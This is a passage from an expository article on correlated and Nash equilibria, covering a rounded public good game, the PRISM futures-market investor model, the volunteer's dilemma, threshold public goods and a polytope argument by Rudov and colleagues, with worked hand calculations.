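With 4 units each, the same tie occurs at any multiplier from 1.75 up to 2. The tie becomes harder to sustain as capital grows, because the amount a player loses by sharing, before rounding, rises with the amount shared, and rounding can hide only a loss of less than 1 unit. With 13 units each and f = 1.9, a player who shares everything ends the last month with 24, while a free rider ends it with 25.

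PRISM's results fit this explanation. With a starting capital of 4 and f close to 2, players in the software's solution share everything in every round, which exact arithmetic would rule out in the last round at any f below 2. At some intermediate values of f, players share different amounts in different rounds, and sometimes randomise. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues also find in *PRISM-games 3.0* that small changes in f between 1.6 and 1.8 alter both the players' computed profits and the inequality between them.

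A cap on capital can have a similar effect. The two-player examples limit each player to 100 units. If both players already have 100, each ends the month with 100 whether they share everything or nothing, so neither loses anything by sharing. In the three-player game, the cap of 300 makes no difference, because even at f = 3 nobody can have more than 135 units after three months.

### Three players in a single month

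Suppose three players each have 5 units, f is 2.5 and one month remains. Half of 5 rounds down to 2, so each player can give 0, 2 or 5. The table shows a player's capital at the end of the month.

| Own contribution | Others give 0 in total | Others give 2 | Others give 4 | Others give 5 | Others give 7 | Others give 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
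| 5 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Contributions of 5, 5 and 2 are a Nash equilibrium. The fund grows from 12 to 30, each player receives 10, and the players end up with 10, 10 and 13. When a player gives 5, the other two give 7 in total, and that player would end up with 10 after any contribution. When a player gives 2, the other two give 10 in total, and that player would also end up with 13 after giving nothing, but with only 12 after giving 5.

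Everyone giving 5 is not an equilibrium, because each player would then have 12 and could have 13 by giving less. One player therefore has to give 2, and all three would like that role. A public lottery can assign it with a one-third chance for each player, so that each expects 11 units, compared with 5 if nobody invests.

Whether the lottery benefits every player again depends on which Nash equilibrium it is compared with. In the best Nash equilibrium that treats all three alike, each player gives 2 and ends up with 8, so the lottery gives each player 3 more on average. Compared with a fixed equilibrium in which two players give 5 and the third gives 2, the lottery gives the first two 1 more each on average and the third 2 less.

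The lottery also leaves the total at 33, and no other device can raise it. In every column of the table, giving nothing leaves a player with at least as much as giving 2 or 5. Giving nothing therefore weakly dominates both, and a device can recommend a positive contribution only when it ties with giving nothing. Every outcome the device uses must then be a Nash equilibrium, and none of these has a total above 33.

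The same argument applies to the last month of any such game with whole-number capital and f below 3. Adding k units to the fund raises a player's return by less than k before rounding, and so by at most k after rounding. A player who contributes can therefore break even but never come out ahead. In the last month, signals can change who gets the most, but they cannot raise the best possible total, so any such gain has to come from earlier months.

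The example also shows that the fairest criterion alone cannot choose between perfectly equal outcomes, even when one pays every player more. Each player gets 5 if nobody invests, 8 if everyone gives 2, and an expected 11 from the lottery. The solvers can use lower-priority objectives to break such ties, which matters for the high total in the published fairest equilibrium. Maximising the lowest expected payoff, an alternative that Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention, would select the lottery or another device that gives everyone 11.

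### Why players might invest before the last month

With two months left, contributing can be strictly better than free riding. Suppose the three players again start with 5 units each and f is 2.5. If they all give 2 in the first month, each then has 8. In the second month, they can all give 4, which leaves each with 14. Everyone giving 4 is an equilibrium in the last month because a player who gave nothing would also have 14.

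A player who gives nothing in the first month would start the second with 8, while the other two would have 6 each. In the best equilibrium from there, the two poorer players give 3 each and the free rider ends up with 13, one less than they would have by contributing. The free rider would have had 8 after the first month either way, so the loss comes from the other players having less to invest.

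Small differences in capital can thus change which investments are possible later, because only certain totals produce the necessary ties. The software uses stored values as the payoffs in earlier months, and these values can change sharply from one state to the next. In principle, these payoffs could resemble those in the road game, where private recommendations raise the total payoff.

### Checking the three-month game

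These examples apply to the published results only if the three-player model also rounds returns down. Kwiatkowska and colleagues have a supporting page for the model files, but a search found no copy of the three-player file. The published number of states is strong indirect evidence that the model does round down. With rounding and a starting capital of 5, the players can have 572 combinations of capital after two months. Each allows 27 combinations of investments in the third month, which gives 15,444 states after that month and 16,202 in total, exactly the published number. With exact fractions, there would be 592 combinations of capital and a total of 16,742 states.

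Working backwards through this rounded game at f = 2.5 gives the following welfare-best Nash equilibrium.

| Stage | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| After month 1, when player 1 gives 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| After month 2, when players 2 and 3 give 3 each | 9 | 8 | 8 | 25 |
| After month 3, when all three give 4 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 43 |

Player 1 gains by giving first. If nobody gave in the first month, the two-month equilibrium described above would follow, and player 1 would have 14 instead of 15. Players 2 and 3 would also have 14 if they gave 2 in the first month, so they have no reason to change.

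No correlated equilibrium found by the same method has a total payoff above 43 units. A public lottery to decide who moves first would even out the payoffs, giving each player an expected 14⅓ units, but would not raise the total. Both equilibria also fall far short of full investment, which would leave each player with 75 units.

This reconstruction therefore does not reproduce a gain in total capital at f = 2.5. The reported gain could come from other multipliers between 1.5 and 3. The software could also have missed the best Nash equilibrium in some states. For games with more than two players, it relies partly on Ipopt, a nonlinear solver that searches for local optima and can miss a better solution elsewhere. Deciding between these explanations would require the data behind the curves.

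### Equilibria that the method leaves out

The software stores only one equilibrium outcome per state, so players cannot threaten to switch to a worse equilibrium if someone deviates. Such threats could raise the total even in this short game. If player 1 gives 2 in the first month as before, the players have 4, 6 and 6. If all three then give half of their capital in each of the last two months, they finish with 14, 15 and 15, a total of 44.

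The software rejects this plan because player 1 could keep the 4 units in the second month. The players would then have 9, 8 and 8, and the stored equilibrium for that state would give player 1 a final capital of 15 instead of 14. But nobody investing is also an equilibrium in the last month. If the others responded to the deviation by investing nothing, player 1 would finish with 9 instead of 14 and would do better to follow the plan.

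This threat works only because rounding creates more than one equilibrium in the last month, so the other players can switch to a worse one.

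## Investors in a simulated futures market

The 2022 study by Kwiatkowska and colleagues also reports that shared signals raise profits for investors in a simulated futures market. These investors do not pay into a common fund, and share values move at random regardless of the investors' choices. A signal can therefore help only if one investor's choices affect another's profit. They do in earlier versions of the game, where two investors who sell in the same month both earn less.

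### The game with one investor

The game comes from McIver and Morgan's *Results on the Quantitative μ-Calculus qMμ* (2007), a paper on reasoning about systems that combine choice and chance. An investor can reserve a fixed number of shares on the first day of any month. The shares arrive one month later, and the investor sells them at that day's value. A player called the market can bar the investor from reserving, but not in the first month and not two months in a row.

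The model file, PRISM's *futures market investor*, keeps track of four main quantities.

| Quantity | At the start | Change each month |
|---|---|---|
| Share value | 5 | Rises or falls by 1, but stays between 0 and the cap |
| Chance of a rise | 50 percent | Goes up or down by 10 percentage points |
| Cap on the share value | 10 | Falls by 1 with probability one half |
| Bar | Not allowed | Allowed unless the market barred the investor the month before |

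The share value tends to move back towards 5. It rises with probability 2/3 when it is below 5, 1/2 when it is at 5 and 1/3 when it is above 5.

At the start of each month, the investor decides whether to reserve and the market decides at the same time whether to bar the investor. The share value then changes. If the market did not bar the investor, a reservation automatically leads to a sale at the new value, and the investor leaves the game. If it did, the reservation fails and the investor can try again the next month. The investor's only real decision is therefore when to reserve. An investor who has not sold when the months run out earns nothing.

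An investor who reserves in the first month sells at 6 or 4 with equal probability, for an average of 5. Waiting can earn more. According to PRISM's page on the game, an investor with no time limit can average 5.75 against a market that bars at random with probability 0.2. Against a market that acts to minimize the sale price, the best average is 5.52, which the investor achieves by reserving as soon as the expected share value in a month is at least the expected return from playing on.

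### How one investor affects another

*PRISM-games*, by Chen, Forejt and colleagues, models two investors who each collect the full share value even if they sell together, so adding a second investor does not by itself make their profits depend on each other's sales. The investors are linked only by the rule that the market can bar at most one of them in a given month.

In *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018), Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues added a direct link between the investors by reducing both their profits if they cash in during the same month. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) kept this rule. Neither paper gives the size of the reduction, but it can be calculated from their results for a three-month game.

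In that game, the second investor and the market both try to keep the first investor's profit low. When the players move in turn, the first investor does best by reserving in the first month, which guarantees an average profit of 3.75. The second investor can see and copy this reservation, so that both sell in the same month. The shares are worth 5 on average by then, so selling together appears to cost each investor a quarter of the share value.

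The results for simultaneous choices provide a check, because the second investor cannot be sure of copying the first when both choose at once. The table shows the first investor's average profit after each pair of choices in the first month, if the cut is a quarter. These figures are hand calculations and do not appear in the published studies.

| | Second investor reserves | Second investor waits |
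|---|---|---|
| First investor reserves | 3.75 | 5 |
| First investor waits | 4.9 | 3.675 |

If only the second investor reserves, the first faces only the market. The market can allow a reservation in the second month or delay it to the third, and if it picks the month that is worse for the investor, the average falls to 4.9. If both investors wait, the second can still arrange to sell at the same time as the first, which leaves the first with three quarters of 4.9.

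The first investor's best plan is to reserve with probability 49/99, or about 0.4949. This guarantees an average of about 4.33 whatever the second investor does. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report the same probability and profit. Their figures fit a proportional cut of 25 percent. A fixed deduction of 1.25 would also explain the 3.75, but it would make the best probability exactly one half.

Two investors who work together against a hostile market can also gain by hiding their plans. When everyone chooses at the same time, the market knows when reserving is attractive but not which investor will reserve, so it may bar the wrong one. Santos explains that in the turn-based game, the market chooses after both investors and can see whom to block. Hiding plans gives no advantage in the equilibrium studies, where the market bars investors at random.

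### Rewards for selling early or late

PRISM's model file also includes formulas in which profit depends on the month of sale. In the table, v is the share value, r is the number of months completed before the sale and M is the total number of months. The last three columns show profit as a multiple of v in an eight-month game.

| Version | Profit | r = 1 | r = 4 | r = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal market | v | 1 | 1 | 1 |
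| Later sales pay more | v · (1 + (r − 1)/M) | 1 | 1.38 | 1.75 |
| Later sales pay more, with fluctuations | v · (1 + (r − 1)/M) · (1 + (r mod 4)/3) | 1.33 | 1.38 | 3.5 |
| Earlier sales pay more | v · (1 + M/(5(r + 1))) | 1.8 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

"r mod 4" is the remainder when r is divided by 4, so the extra factor in the third version cycles through 4/3, 5/3, 2 and 1.

None of these formulas includes a term for another investor. They affect the interaction only by changing when each investor wants to sell, and therefore how often two investors want to sell in the same month. Kwiatkowska and colleagues pair an investor who earns more from early sales with one who earns more from late sales. In the Nash equilibrium with the highest total profit, the first investor reserves as soon as possible, and the second waits until the shares become more likely to fall or until the second-to-last month.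 Investors with such different preferences are already unlikely to sell in the same month, so a signal can do little to improve their coordination.

### Who should sell first

A signal is more useful when both investors have the same profit formula. Suppose two investors play for two months in the normal market, the same-month cut is 25 percent, and the market bars each investor independently with probability 0.2. The market cannot bar anyone in the first month, so reserving at once is safe. An investor who waits has only one more chance to reserve.

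| | Investor 2 reserves now | Investor 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Investor 1 reserves now | 3.75, 3.75 | 5, 4 |
| Investor 1 waits | 4, 5 | 3.2, 3.2 |

An investor who waits has an 80 percent chance that the market will allow the reservation and the later sale. If only one investor waits, that investor sells alone and earns an average profit of 0.8 × 5, or 4. If both wait, an investor who sells has an 80 percent chance of selling in the same month as the other and losing a quarter of the value. Each therefore averages 0.8 × (0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 5), or 3.2.

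As in the road game, each investor wants to do the opposite of the other. In each of the two pure Nash equilibria, one investor reserves now and the other waits, and the one who goes first earns 1 more than the other. In the mixed equilibrium, each investor reserves now with probability about 0.88 and has an expected payoff of about 3.90. Both reserve now more than three quarters of the time, so they usually lose a quarter of their profits.

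A fair coin toss that both investors can see could decide who reserves first. The investor chosen to go first obeys, because reserving pays 5 and waiting would pay 3.2. The other investor also obeys, because waiting pays 4 and reserving would pay 3.75. Each expects 4.5 before the toss, about 15 percent more than in the mixed equilibrium.

With the coin, the total is 9, the same as in the pure equilibria. An investor earns on average half a unit less than by always going first and half a unit more than by always going second. Private recommendations, which helped in the road game, cannot raise the total here because no cell in the table adds up to more than 9.

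As at the crossing, a signal lets the players achieve fairness with less loss of total profit. The coin makes expected profits equal and keeps the total at 9, while independent mixing lowers it by 13 percent, to about 7.80.

### When a bar is too likely

The coin works only because the risk of being barred is smaller than the cut for reserving in the same month. If the market bars a waiting investor with probability q, an investor who waits while the other reserves expects 5(1 − q). Reserving at the same time pays 3.75, so waiting is worthwhile only if q is below 25 percent.

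At a bar probability of 30 percent, an investor told to wait would expect to earn 3.5 by waiting and would reserve instead. Reserving now is also better if the other investor waits, so it strictly dominates waiting. Both investors therefore reserve and earn 3.75 each. They would average 4.25 each if a coin toss could bind them to take turns, but the investor told to wait has no reason to obey. Between bar probabilities of 25 and 50 percent, taking turns would raise the total profit, but no signal can get the investors to do it, just as no signal can get players to contribute in the linear public good game.

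Rewards for late sales can reverse the order investors prefer. If the same cut applies to the version in which later sales pay more, a sale at the end of the second month brings in 1.5 times the share value. An investor who waits while the other reserves then expects 6, and the one who goes first still expects 5. Both would want to go second, and a coin toss could decide the order here too.

### What a third month changes

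In a three-month game with a bar probability of 0.2, going second no longer lowers an investor's expected profit. An investor who waits can reserve in the second month and, if the market bars that attempt, try again in the third, when another bar is impossible. One investor can therefore reserve in the first month while the other waits, and each has an expected profit of 5.

This is a Nash equilibrium, and 5 is also the most an investor could average over three months without competition. Since a competitor can only lower an investor's profit, no signal can earn either of them more than this equilibrium does. Signals can still help investors who would otherwise play a worse equilibrium, for example because they cannot agree on who should wait.

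Under these rules, any gain over the best Nash equilibrium must come from games of four months or more. Longer games give investors time to wait until a rise is more likely, and both may then want to reserve in the same month. But coordination can add only a limited amount, because with a bar probability of 0.2, even a lone investor with unlimited time averages 5.75, only 15 percent more than by reserving immediately.

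### The reported comparison

In the 2022 study by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, each investor maximises their own profit while the market bars investors at random. The study compares Nash and correlated equilibria for two investors, but reports only correlated equilibria for three because the Nash computation timed out. The main timing tests use a 0.2 probability of being barred and the same month-by-month method as for the public good game.

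| | Two investors | Three investors |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 8 | 5 |
| States | 71,731 | 83,081 |
| Transitions between states | 315,804 | 462,920 |
| Time for welfare-best correlated equilibrium | 47.5 seconds | 79.3 seconds |
| Time for fairest correlated equilibrium | 2,401.9 seconds | 861.2 seconds |

They conclude that correlated equilibria can improve investors' returns. Choosing the fairest equilibrium lowers some investors' profits, but they describe the loss as limited, particularly with correlated equilibria. This agrees with the two-month example. As with the public good game, the paper presents the results only as curves, so it gives no exact figures for the gain from correlation or the cost of fairness. The results for three investors can show what fairness costs within correlated equilibria, but not whether signals improve on Nash equilibrium.

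The paper also does not say whether it keeps the 25 percent cut. The investors in its two-investor game must interact in some way if signals raise profits there, but the charts suggest that the rules or settings may differ from those above. The scale for two investors runs from 4.4 to 5.4 for games of two to nine months, but the investor who goes second in the two-month example earns only 4. The chart may therefore use a lower bar probability.

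For three investors, Kwiatkowska and colleagues show profits on a scale from 1.5 to 3 for games of up to eight months. A profit cut for selling in the same month would not alone explain such low profits, because with a starting value of 5 and eight months, three investors could sell in different months and each earn about 5. The three-investor game must therefore have a different starting value, a different profit formula or a penalty that investors cannot avoid by taking turns. The number of states helped to identify the rules of the public good game, but it cannot do so here because a profit cut changes the payoffs without adding or removing states.

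An earlier comparison by Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2020) gives some indication of when coordination is valuable. They find that two investors' Nash profits rise when the investors have more months and the market is less likely to bar them. Both changes reduce what an investor loses by waiting while the other sells.

### What the model leaves out

In a real market, prices depend on what people buy and sell. In this model, neither reservations nor sales affect the share value. The same-month cut roughly substitutes for the fall in price when several people sell at once, but it applies only to those who sold and disappears the following month. A signal can therefore affect the timing of investors' trades but not the share value.

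Investors also have no private information. They all know the current share value, its cap and the exact chance that it will rise next month, so they never disagree about what the shares are worth or try to learn from each other's trades. A recommendation gives them information only about one another's plans.

The investors cannot lose money either. "Profit" in the normal market is the sale value, without subtracting the cost of the shares, so the worst possible result is zero. Each investor also makes at most one sale. A real investor told to go second might instead buy from the first, sell part of a holding early or stay out of the market, and any of these options could change whether the recommendation is worth following.

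## A public good that needs only a few contributors

The two investors in the futures market had to settle who would go first. With many public goods, people similarly have to settle who will contribute, because one or a few contributors are enough for everyone. For example, someone has to get up when the baby cries or call the police about a noisy neighbour, but a second call adds nothing.

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed the simplest case. Each of n players decides whether to pay a cost c between 0 and 1. If at least one player pays, all of them gain 1, so each player who pays ends up with 1 − c and each player who doesn't gets 1. If nobody pays, everyone gets 0. Unlike in the linear public good game, abstaining is not a dominant action, because a player who knew that nobody else would pay would rather pay.

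### When each player decides alone

The game has n pure Nash equilibria, each with a different player as the only volunteer. Diekmann (1993) points out that players usually cannot reach them without coordination. If the players are in identical positions and cannot communicate, the only equilibrium that treats them all alike is mixed.

Let q be the probability that a player abstains. Paying gives 1 − c for certain. Abstaining gives 1 unless all n − 1 other players abstain too, so its expected payoff is 1 − qⁿ⁻¹. The two are equal when

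qⁿ⁻¹ = c, or q = c^(1/(n − 1))

With three players and a cost of 0.6, q is the square root of 0.6, or about 0.775. All three players abstain with probability q³, so the good goes unprovided about 46 percent of the time. Each player expects 0.4, which is no more than they would get by always paying.

The three players together expect 1.2, half of the 2.4 they would share if exactly one of them always paid. About 1.12 of the lost 1.2 comes from cases in which nobody pays. The rest comes from the 13 percent of cases in which two or three players pay when one would have been enough.

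Adding players makes it more likely that nobody volunteers. At the same cost, this happens 36 percent of the time with two players and 57 percent with ten, approaching 60 percent as the group grows. Each player's expected payoff stays at 0.4. Diekmann connected this pattern to the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968, in which bystanders to an emergency each leave it to the others to help. The pattern depends on volunteers not reducing each other's costs. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) shows that if the cost falls with every additional volunteer, larger groups can be more likely to get the good, provided the initial cost is low enough.

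### Naming a volunteer

Suppose a device picks one of the three players to contribute, each with equal probability. Each player then contributes a third of the time and has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8, twice as much as in the mixed equilibrium.

The named player knows that the other two will abstain, and obeys because paying gives 0.4 and refusing gives 0. Each of the others knows that somebody will pay, and obeys because abstaining gives 1 and paying gives 0.4.

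Neither constraint is close to binding, so players can follow the arrangement even when they are quite unsure that the others will. The named player should pay unless the chance that someone else will contribute is above 40 percent, and the others should stay out unless the chance that the good will fail without them is above 60 percent.

Each outcome of the draw is a Nash equilibrium, so a public lottery works as well as private messages. Ordinary events can serve as the lottery. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, give the example of peacekeeping, where the location of a crisis helps determine who sends troops. Countries such as Australia send more peacekeepers to crises around the Pacific, and NATO members send more to crises in Europe. Governments don't know where the next crisis will be when they agree to such an arrangement.

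The draw has to come before people decide whether to volunteer. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, considers a version in which people volunteer anonymously and only one volunteer has to do the job. This lowers the expected cost of volunteering, but each player still hopes the others will come forward. With three players and a cost of 0.6, each player volunteers with probability about 0.36 in the symmetric equilibrium. The good fails 26 percent of the time and each player expects 0.59, which is better than 0.4 but well short of 0.8. Bergstrom proves that failure still becomes more likely as the group grows.

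### Why the total does not rise above the best Nash equilibrium

In a pure Nash equilibrium, the volunteer gets 0.4 and the other two get 1 each, for a total of 2.4. The lottery's total is also 2.4. Even a mediator who could give the players orders could not raise it, because the good needs one payment and any further payment is wasted.

The lottery therefore doubles everyone's payoff compared with independent mixing, but it only redistributes payoffs if the group already has a regular volunteer. That volunteer would gain 0.4 on average from switching to the lottery, and the others would each lose 0.2. No other device could pay all three players more than every Nash equilibrium does, because each player gets 1, the highest payoff in the game, in any equilibrium where someone else always volunteers.

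A device is therefore most valuable to a group that has no other way of choosing who contributes, and the gain over independent mixing grows with the number of players. With ten players and a cost of 0.6, a lottery gives each player an expected payoff of 0.94, while independent mixing still gives each 0.4.

### Taking turns

If the same people face the task repeatedly, they can use the calendar in place of a lottery. Player 1 pays in the first round, player 2 in the second and player 3 in the third, and then the order starts again. Over three rounds each player pays once and averages 0.8, just as with the random draw. (If the game might stop partway through a cycle, the players can draw lots for the starting order.)

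The rota works without threats. In every round it selects a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, so the player whose turn it is does best to contribute even in the last round, when the others can no longer retaliate. Contributions therefore do not unravel from the last round the way they did in the linear game.

People sometimes find such a rota without talking. In *The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer's dilemma*, Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet (2021) had groups of three play 48 rounds. The good was worth 80 cents to each player and volunteering cost 50 cents, close to the ratio in the example above. Participants saw everyone's choices after each round. In the 32 groups with equal costs, all three players took regular turns in 34 percent of rounds on average, and one player was the regular volunteer in 6 percent.

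In another 32 groups, one player could volunteer for 30 cents. That player was the regular sole volunteer in 30 percent of rounds, and three-way turn-taking fell to 7 percent. The difference in cost singled out one player, as a signal would, but always the same one.

Przepiorka and colleagues measured beforehand how much participants cared about other people's payoffs, and found that groups whose members cared more took turns less. A follow-up analysis suggests that members of these groups more often volunteered at the same time, which wasted money.

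Riyanto and Roy (2017), in *It's Your Turn*, found more turn-taking in groups of three that played 30 rounds. With equal costs, 9 of 13 groups took perfect turns when the good needed one contributor, and 8 of 13 did when it needed two. But each round lasted a minute, and players could watch the others commit before deciding, which removed much of the guesswork.

When Riyanto and Roy drew new, unequal costs in each round and showed them to everyone, only one of 27 groups took turns. In more than 90 percent of the rounds with the right number of contributors, the players with the lowest costs contributed. The random costs served as a public lottery that also selected the players who could contribute at the lowest cost. When players saw only their own costs, they had to decide without this shared signal, and groups that needed two contributors got the good in 78 percent of rounds, compared with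 91 percent when costs were visible.

A rota can also adapt to private costs. *Taking turns* (Leo, 2017) studies two people who alternate at a task but sometimes swap turns when the task becomes unusually costly for one of them. Leo finds this arrangement surprisingly efficient, even compared with schemes that use money.

### Goods that need several contributors

Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (1984) studies the general case, in which the group gets the good if at least k of its n members make a fixed contribution. It is a Nash equilibrium for exactly k players to contribute. If k is 2 or more, it is also a Nash equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because no player can provide the good alone.

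A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly k − 1 of the other players contribute. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, call a player in that position pivotal. Contributing always costs a player c and earns them 1 only if they are pivotal. In a symmetric mixed equilibrium, where every player contributes with the same probability p, the probability of being pivotal must therefore equal c.

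With three players and two contributions needed, a player is pivotal when exactly one of the other two contributes. This has probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. At a cost of 0.6, contributing isn't worthwhile for any value of p, so the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, and everyone gets 0.

A device that names two of the three players at random raises each player's expected payoff from 0 to 1 − 0.6 × 2/3, or 0.6. A named player knows that one other player will pay, so paying gives 0.4 and refusing gives 0. The player left out gets 1 by abstaining and 0.4 by paying. As before, the total payoff is 1.8, the same as in the pure equilibria where the players get 0.4, 0.4 and 1.

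At lower costs, independent players can sometimes provide the good, but they do worse as the group grows. The table compares expected payoffs when two contributions are needed and each costs 0.4. The middle column shows the payoff in the best symmetric equilibrium, calculated from Nöldeke and Peña's condition.

| Players | Independent choice | Two players named at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
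| 4 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.90 |

Nöldeke and Peña prove that, for any fixed threshold above 1, both the payoff and the chance of getting the good in the best symmetric equilibrium fall as the group grows. With a device, extra members help because the same total cost is split among more people.

The device requires more trust here than in the volunteer's dilemma, where a named player could provide the good alone. A named player who pays 0.6 loses that contribution if the other named player doesn't pay, so each has to be at least 60 percent sure that the other will.

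Palfrey and Rosenthal also consider a refund rule, which removes that risk by returning contributions if the group misses the threshold. They show that every mixed equilibrium without refunds has a counterpart with refunds in which the expected number of contributors is higher. In the three-player game at a cost of 0.6, refunds create a symmetric equilibrium in which each player contributes with probability 4/7 and expects about 0.33, a little more than half of what the device provides.

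### When extra contributions are still useful

Cavaliere (2001) argues in *Coordination and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods by Correlated Equilibria* that earlier work had shown the right number of people could contribute in equilibrium but had not explained how they would decide who contributes. Experiments had found that communication helped. Cavaliere models communication as a way of playing a correlated equilibrium and shows that efficient correlated equilibria exist when contributions beyond the threshold add no value.

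The result changes if extra contributions still benefit the others. The best outcome may then need more contributors than would willingly obey, so a device can sometimes reach only the best outcome that the obedience constraints allow. In the road game, for example, the total payoff is highest when both neighbours pay, but the mediator can recommend that at most a third of the time.

In such games, private recommendations become useful again. In one of Arce and Sandler's two-country examples, they give both countries higher payoffs than any Nash equilibrium does, which is impossible with a plain threshold that leaves some players free to abstain.

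### Making the signal by talking

Players without a mediator may be able to create the signal through cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. The spoken lottery for two players extends to three. Each says "one", "two" or "three" at the same moment, and the remainder when the sum is divided by 3 determines who volunteers, or who is excused if the good needs two contributors. The draw is fair as long as one player picks each number with equal probability, even if the other two work together.

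Simple promises can be less effective. Suppose that the three players in the volunteer's dilemma first announce, all at once, whether they will pay. If exactly one says yes, that player pays. Otherwise, they fall back on the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player the same expected payoff as volunteering, 0.4. A player who says yes therefore expects 0.4 whatever the others say. A player who says no also expects at least 0.4, and gets 1 if exactly one of the others says yes. Nobody has a reason to offer, so the announcements do not help.

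Coordinating through talk is even harder when players know only their own costs, because the group wants the players with the lowest costs to contribute, while every player wants to appear to have a high cost. *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1991) reports an experiment in which participants could send one of two messages before playing a game that required two of three players to contribute. Participants responded strongly to the messages they received but were less systematic about the ones they sent, and the overall results were mixed.

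Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy (2017), in *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games*, returned to groups of three with a threshold of two and private costs. They compared two-valued messages, a larger set of numerical messages and unrestricted text chat, and calculated how much each could improve efficiency in theory. Only chat produced significant gains, which reached the theoretical limit, perhaps because people who chat can propose a specific plan and check that the others accept it. That is hard to do with a single number.

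In theory, talk helps less in some related games. Chang (2020), in *Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?*, finds that when people have private information and nobody can be excluded from the good, cheap talk has no equilibrium in which messages reveal anything. If the group can exclude people who do not contribute, enough rounds of talk can lead to an efficient outcome. A spoken lottery does not rely on players to report their costs honestly, because nobody has to reveal them, but this also means it cannot select the players with the lowest costs.

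## Large groups in which many players randomise

In the threshold games, naming contributors at random gave higher payoffs than independent mixing, and the advantage grew with group size. Rudov and colleagues show that this pattern is more general. If three or more players randomise in a Nash equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium has a higher total payoff, except in unusual games. If enough players randomise, some correlated equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff.

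### The corners of a set of equilibria

In the proof, the correlated equilibria of a game are the points of a solid shape. In the road game, a correlated equilibrium consists of four probabilities that add up to 1. Three of them determine the fourth, so each equilibrium is a point in three-dimensional space. Each obedience constraint limits the equilibria to one side of a plane, and so does each requirement that a probability not be negative. The points that meet all these conditions form a polytope, which is a solid with flat faces, straight edges and corners. Larger games have polytopes with more dimensions.

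An extreme point of a polytope is a corner, a point that does not lie between two other points of the polytope. The road game's polytope has five extreme points.

| Corner | Both press | Only row presses | Only column presses | Both yield | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row always presses, column yields | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4, 1 |
| Column always presses, row yields | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 4 |
| Independent mixing | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2, 2 |
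| Three cards, including "both yield" | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2.67, 2.67 |
| Three cards, including "both press" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67, 1.67 |

The expected total payoff and the chance of any particular outcome are both linear goals, meaning that each is a weighted sum of the probabilities. From a point that is not a corner, one can move in two opposite directions along a straight line and stay inside the polytope. A linear goal rises in one of those directions unless it is constant along the line. If a planner's linear goal has a single best equilibrium, that equilibrium is therefore at a corner, and the planner can improve on any Nash equilibrium that is not at a corner.

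All three Nash equilibria of the road game are corners, so each is best for some planner. For example, a planner who wanted to maximise the sum of the players' cubed payoffs would choose one of the two pure equilibria.

### What a third player changes

The main theorem of Rudov and colleagues is that a regular Nash equilibrium is a corner exactly when at most two players randomise. ("Regular" excludes some fragile equilibria, described below.)

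The argument works by counting equations. Suppose that k players each randomise between two actions. Their actions can combine in 2ᵏ ways, so a change to the equilibrium is a list of 2ᵏ numbers, one for the change in each combination's probability. These numbers must add up to zero, which is one equation. Each player must also stay indifferent after either of two recommendations, which adds 2k equations. The indifference must be exact because the line must extend in both directions from the equilibrium. If a step in one direction made a player strictly prefer to obey a recommendation, the same step in the other direction would make that player disobey it.

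With 2ᵏ unknowns and 2k + 1 equations, at least 2ᵏ − 2k − 1 independent directions of change remain. For two players this bound is −1, so there may be no such direction. Each new player doubles the number of unknowns but adds only two equations, so the bound rises to 1 for three players, 7 for four and 1,003 for ten.

The three-player threshold game provides an example of such a direction. Each player gains 1 if at least two of them contribute, and contributing costs 0.4. In the better symmetric equilibrium, each player contributes with probability 0.72 and has an expected payoff of 0.52. The table, calculated by hand, shows a change in the probabilities that keeps every player indifferent.

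| Outcome | Probability under independent mixing | Relative change | Probability at the end of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 0.021 | −4 | 0 |
| One particular player contributes alone | 0.055 | −1 | 0.05 |
| One particular pair contributes | 0.145 | +1 | 0.15 |
| All three contribute | 0.379 | +4 | 0.40 |

The two middle rows each stand for three outcomes, so the changes cancel out. The line ends where the probability that nobody contributes reaches zero. At that point, a player has a 40 percent chance of being pivotal whether told to contribute or to abstain. That chance equals the cost of contributing, so players are willing to follow either instruction. Each player's expected payoff is now 0.55.

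The line passes through the worse symmetric equilibrium, in which each player contributes with probability 0.28 and has an expected payoff of 0.08. In the other direction, it ends at a device that yields each player only 0.05. The theorem therefore shows that both a better and a worse device exist, but it does not identify the best one, since naming two contributors at random yields 0.73.

When players randomise over different numbers of actions, equations can outnumber unknowns. If one player uses four actions and two others use two each, there are 16 unknowns and 17 equations. But Rudov and colleagues show that no regular equilibrium has this form. The player with four actions must be indifferent among them, which puts three conditions on the other two players, who have only two adjustable probabilities between them. Once such cases are excluded, unknowns always outnumber equations when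 three or more players randomise, which leaves at least one free direction.

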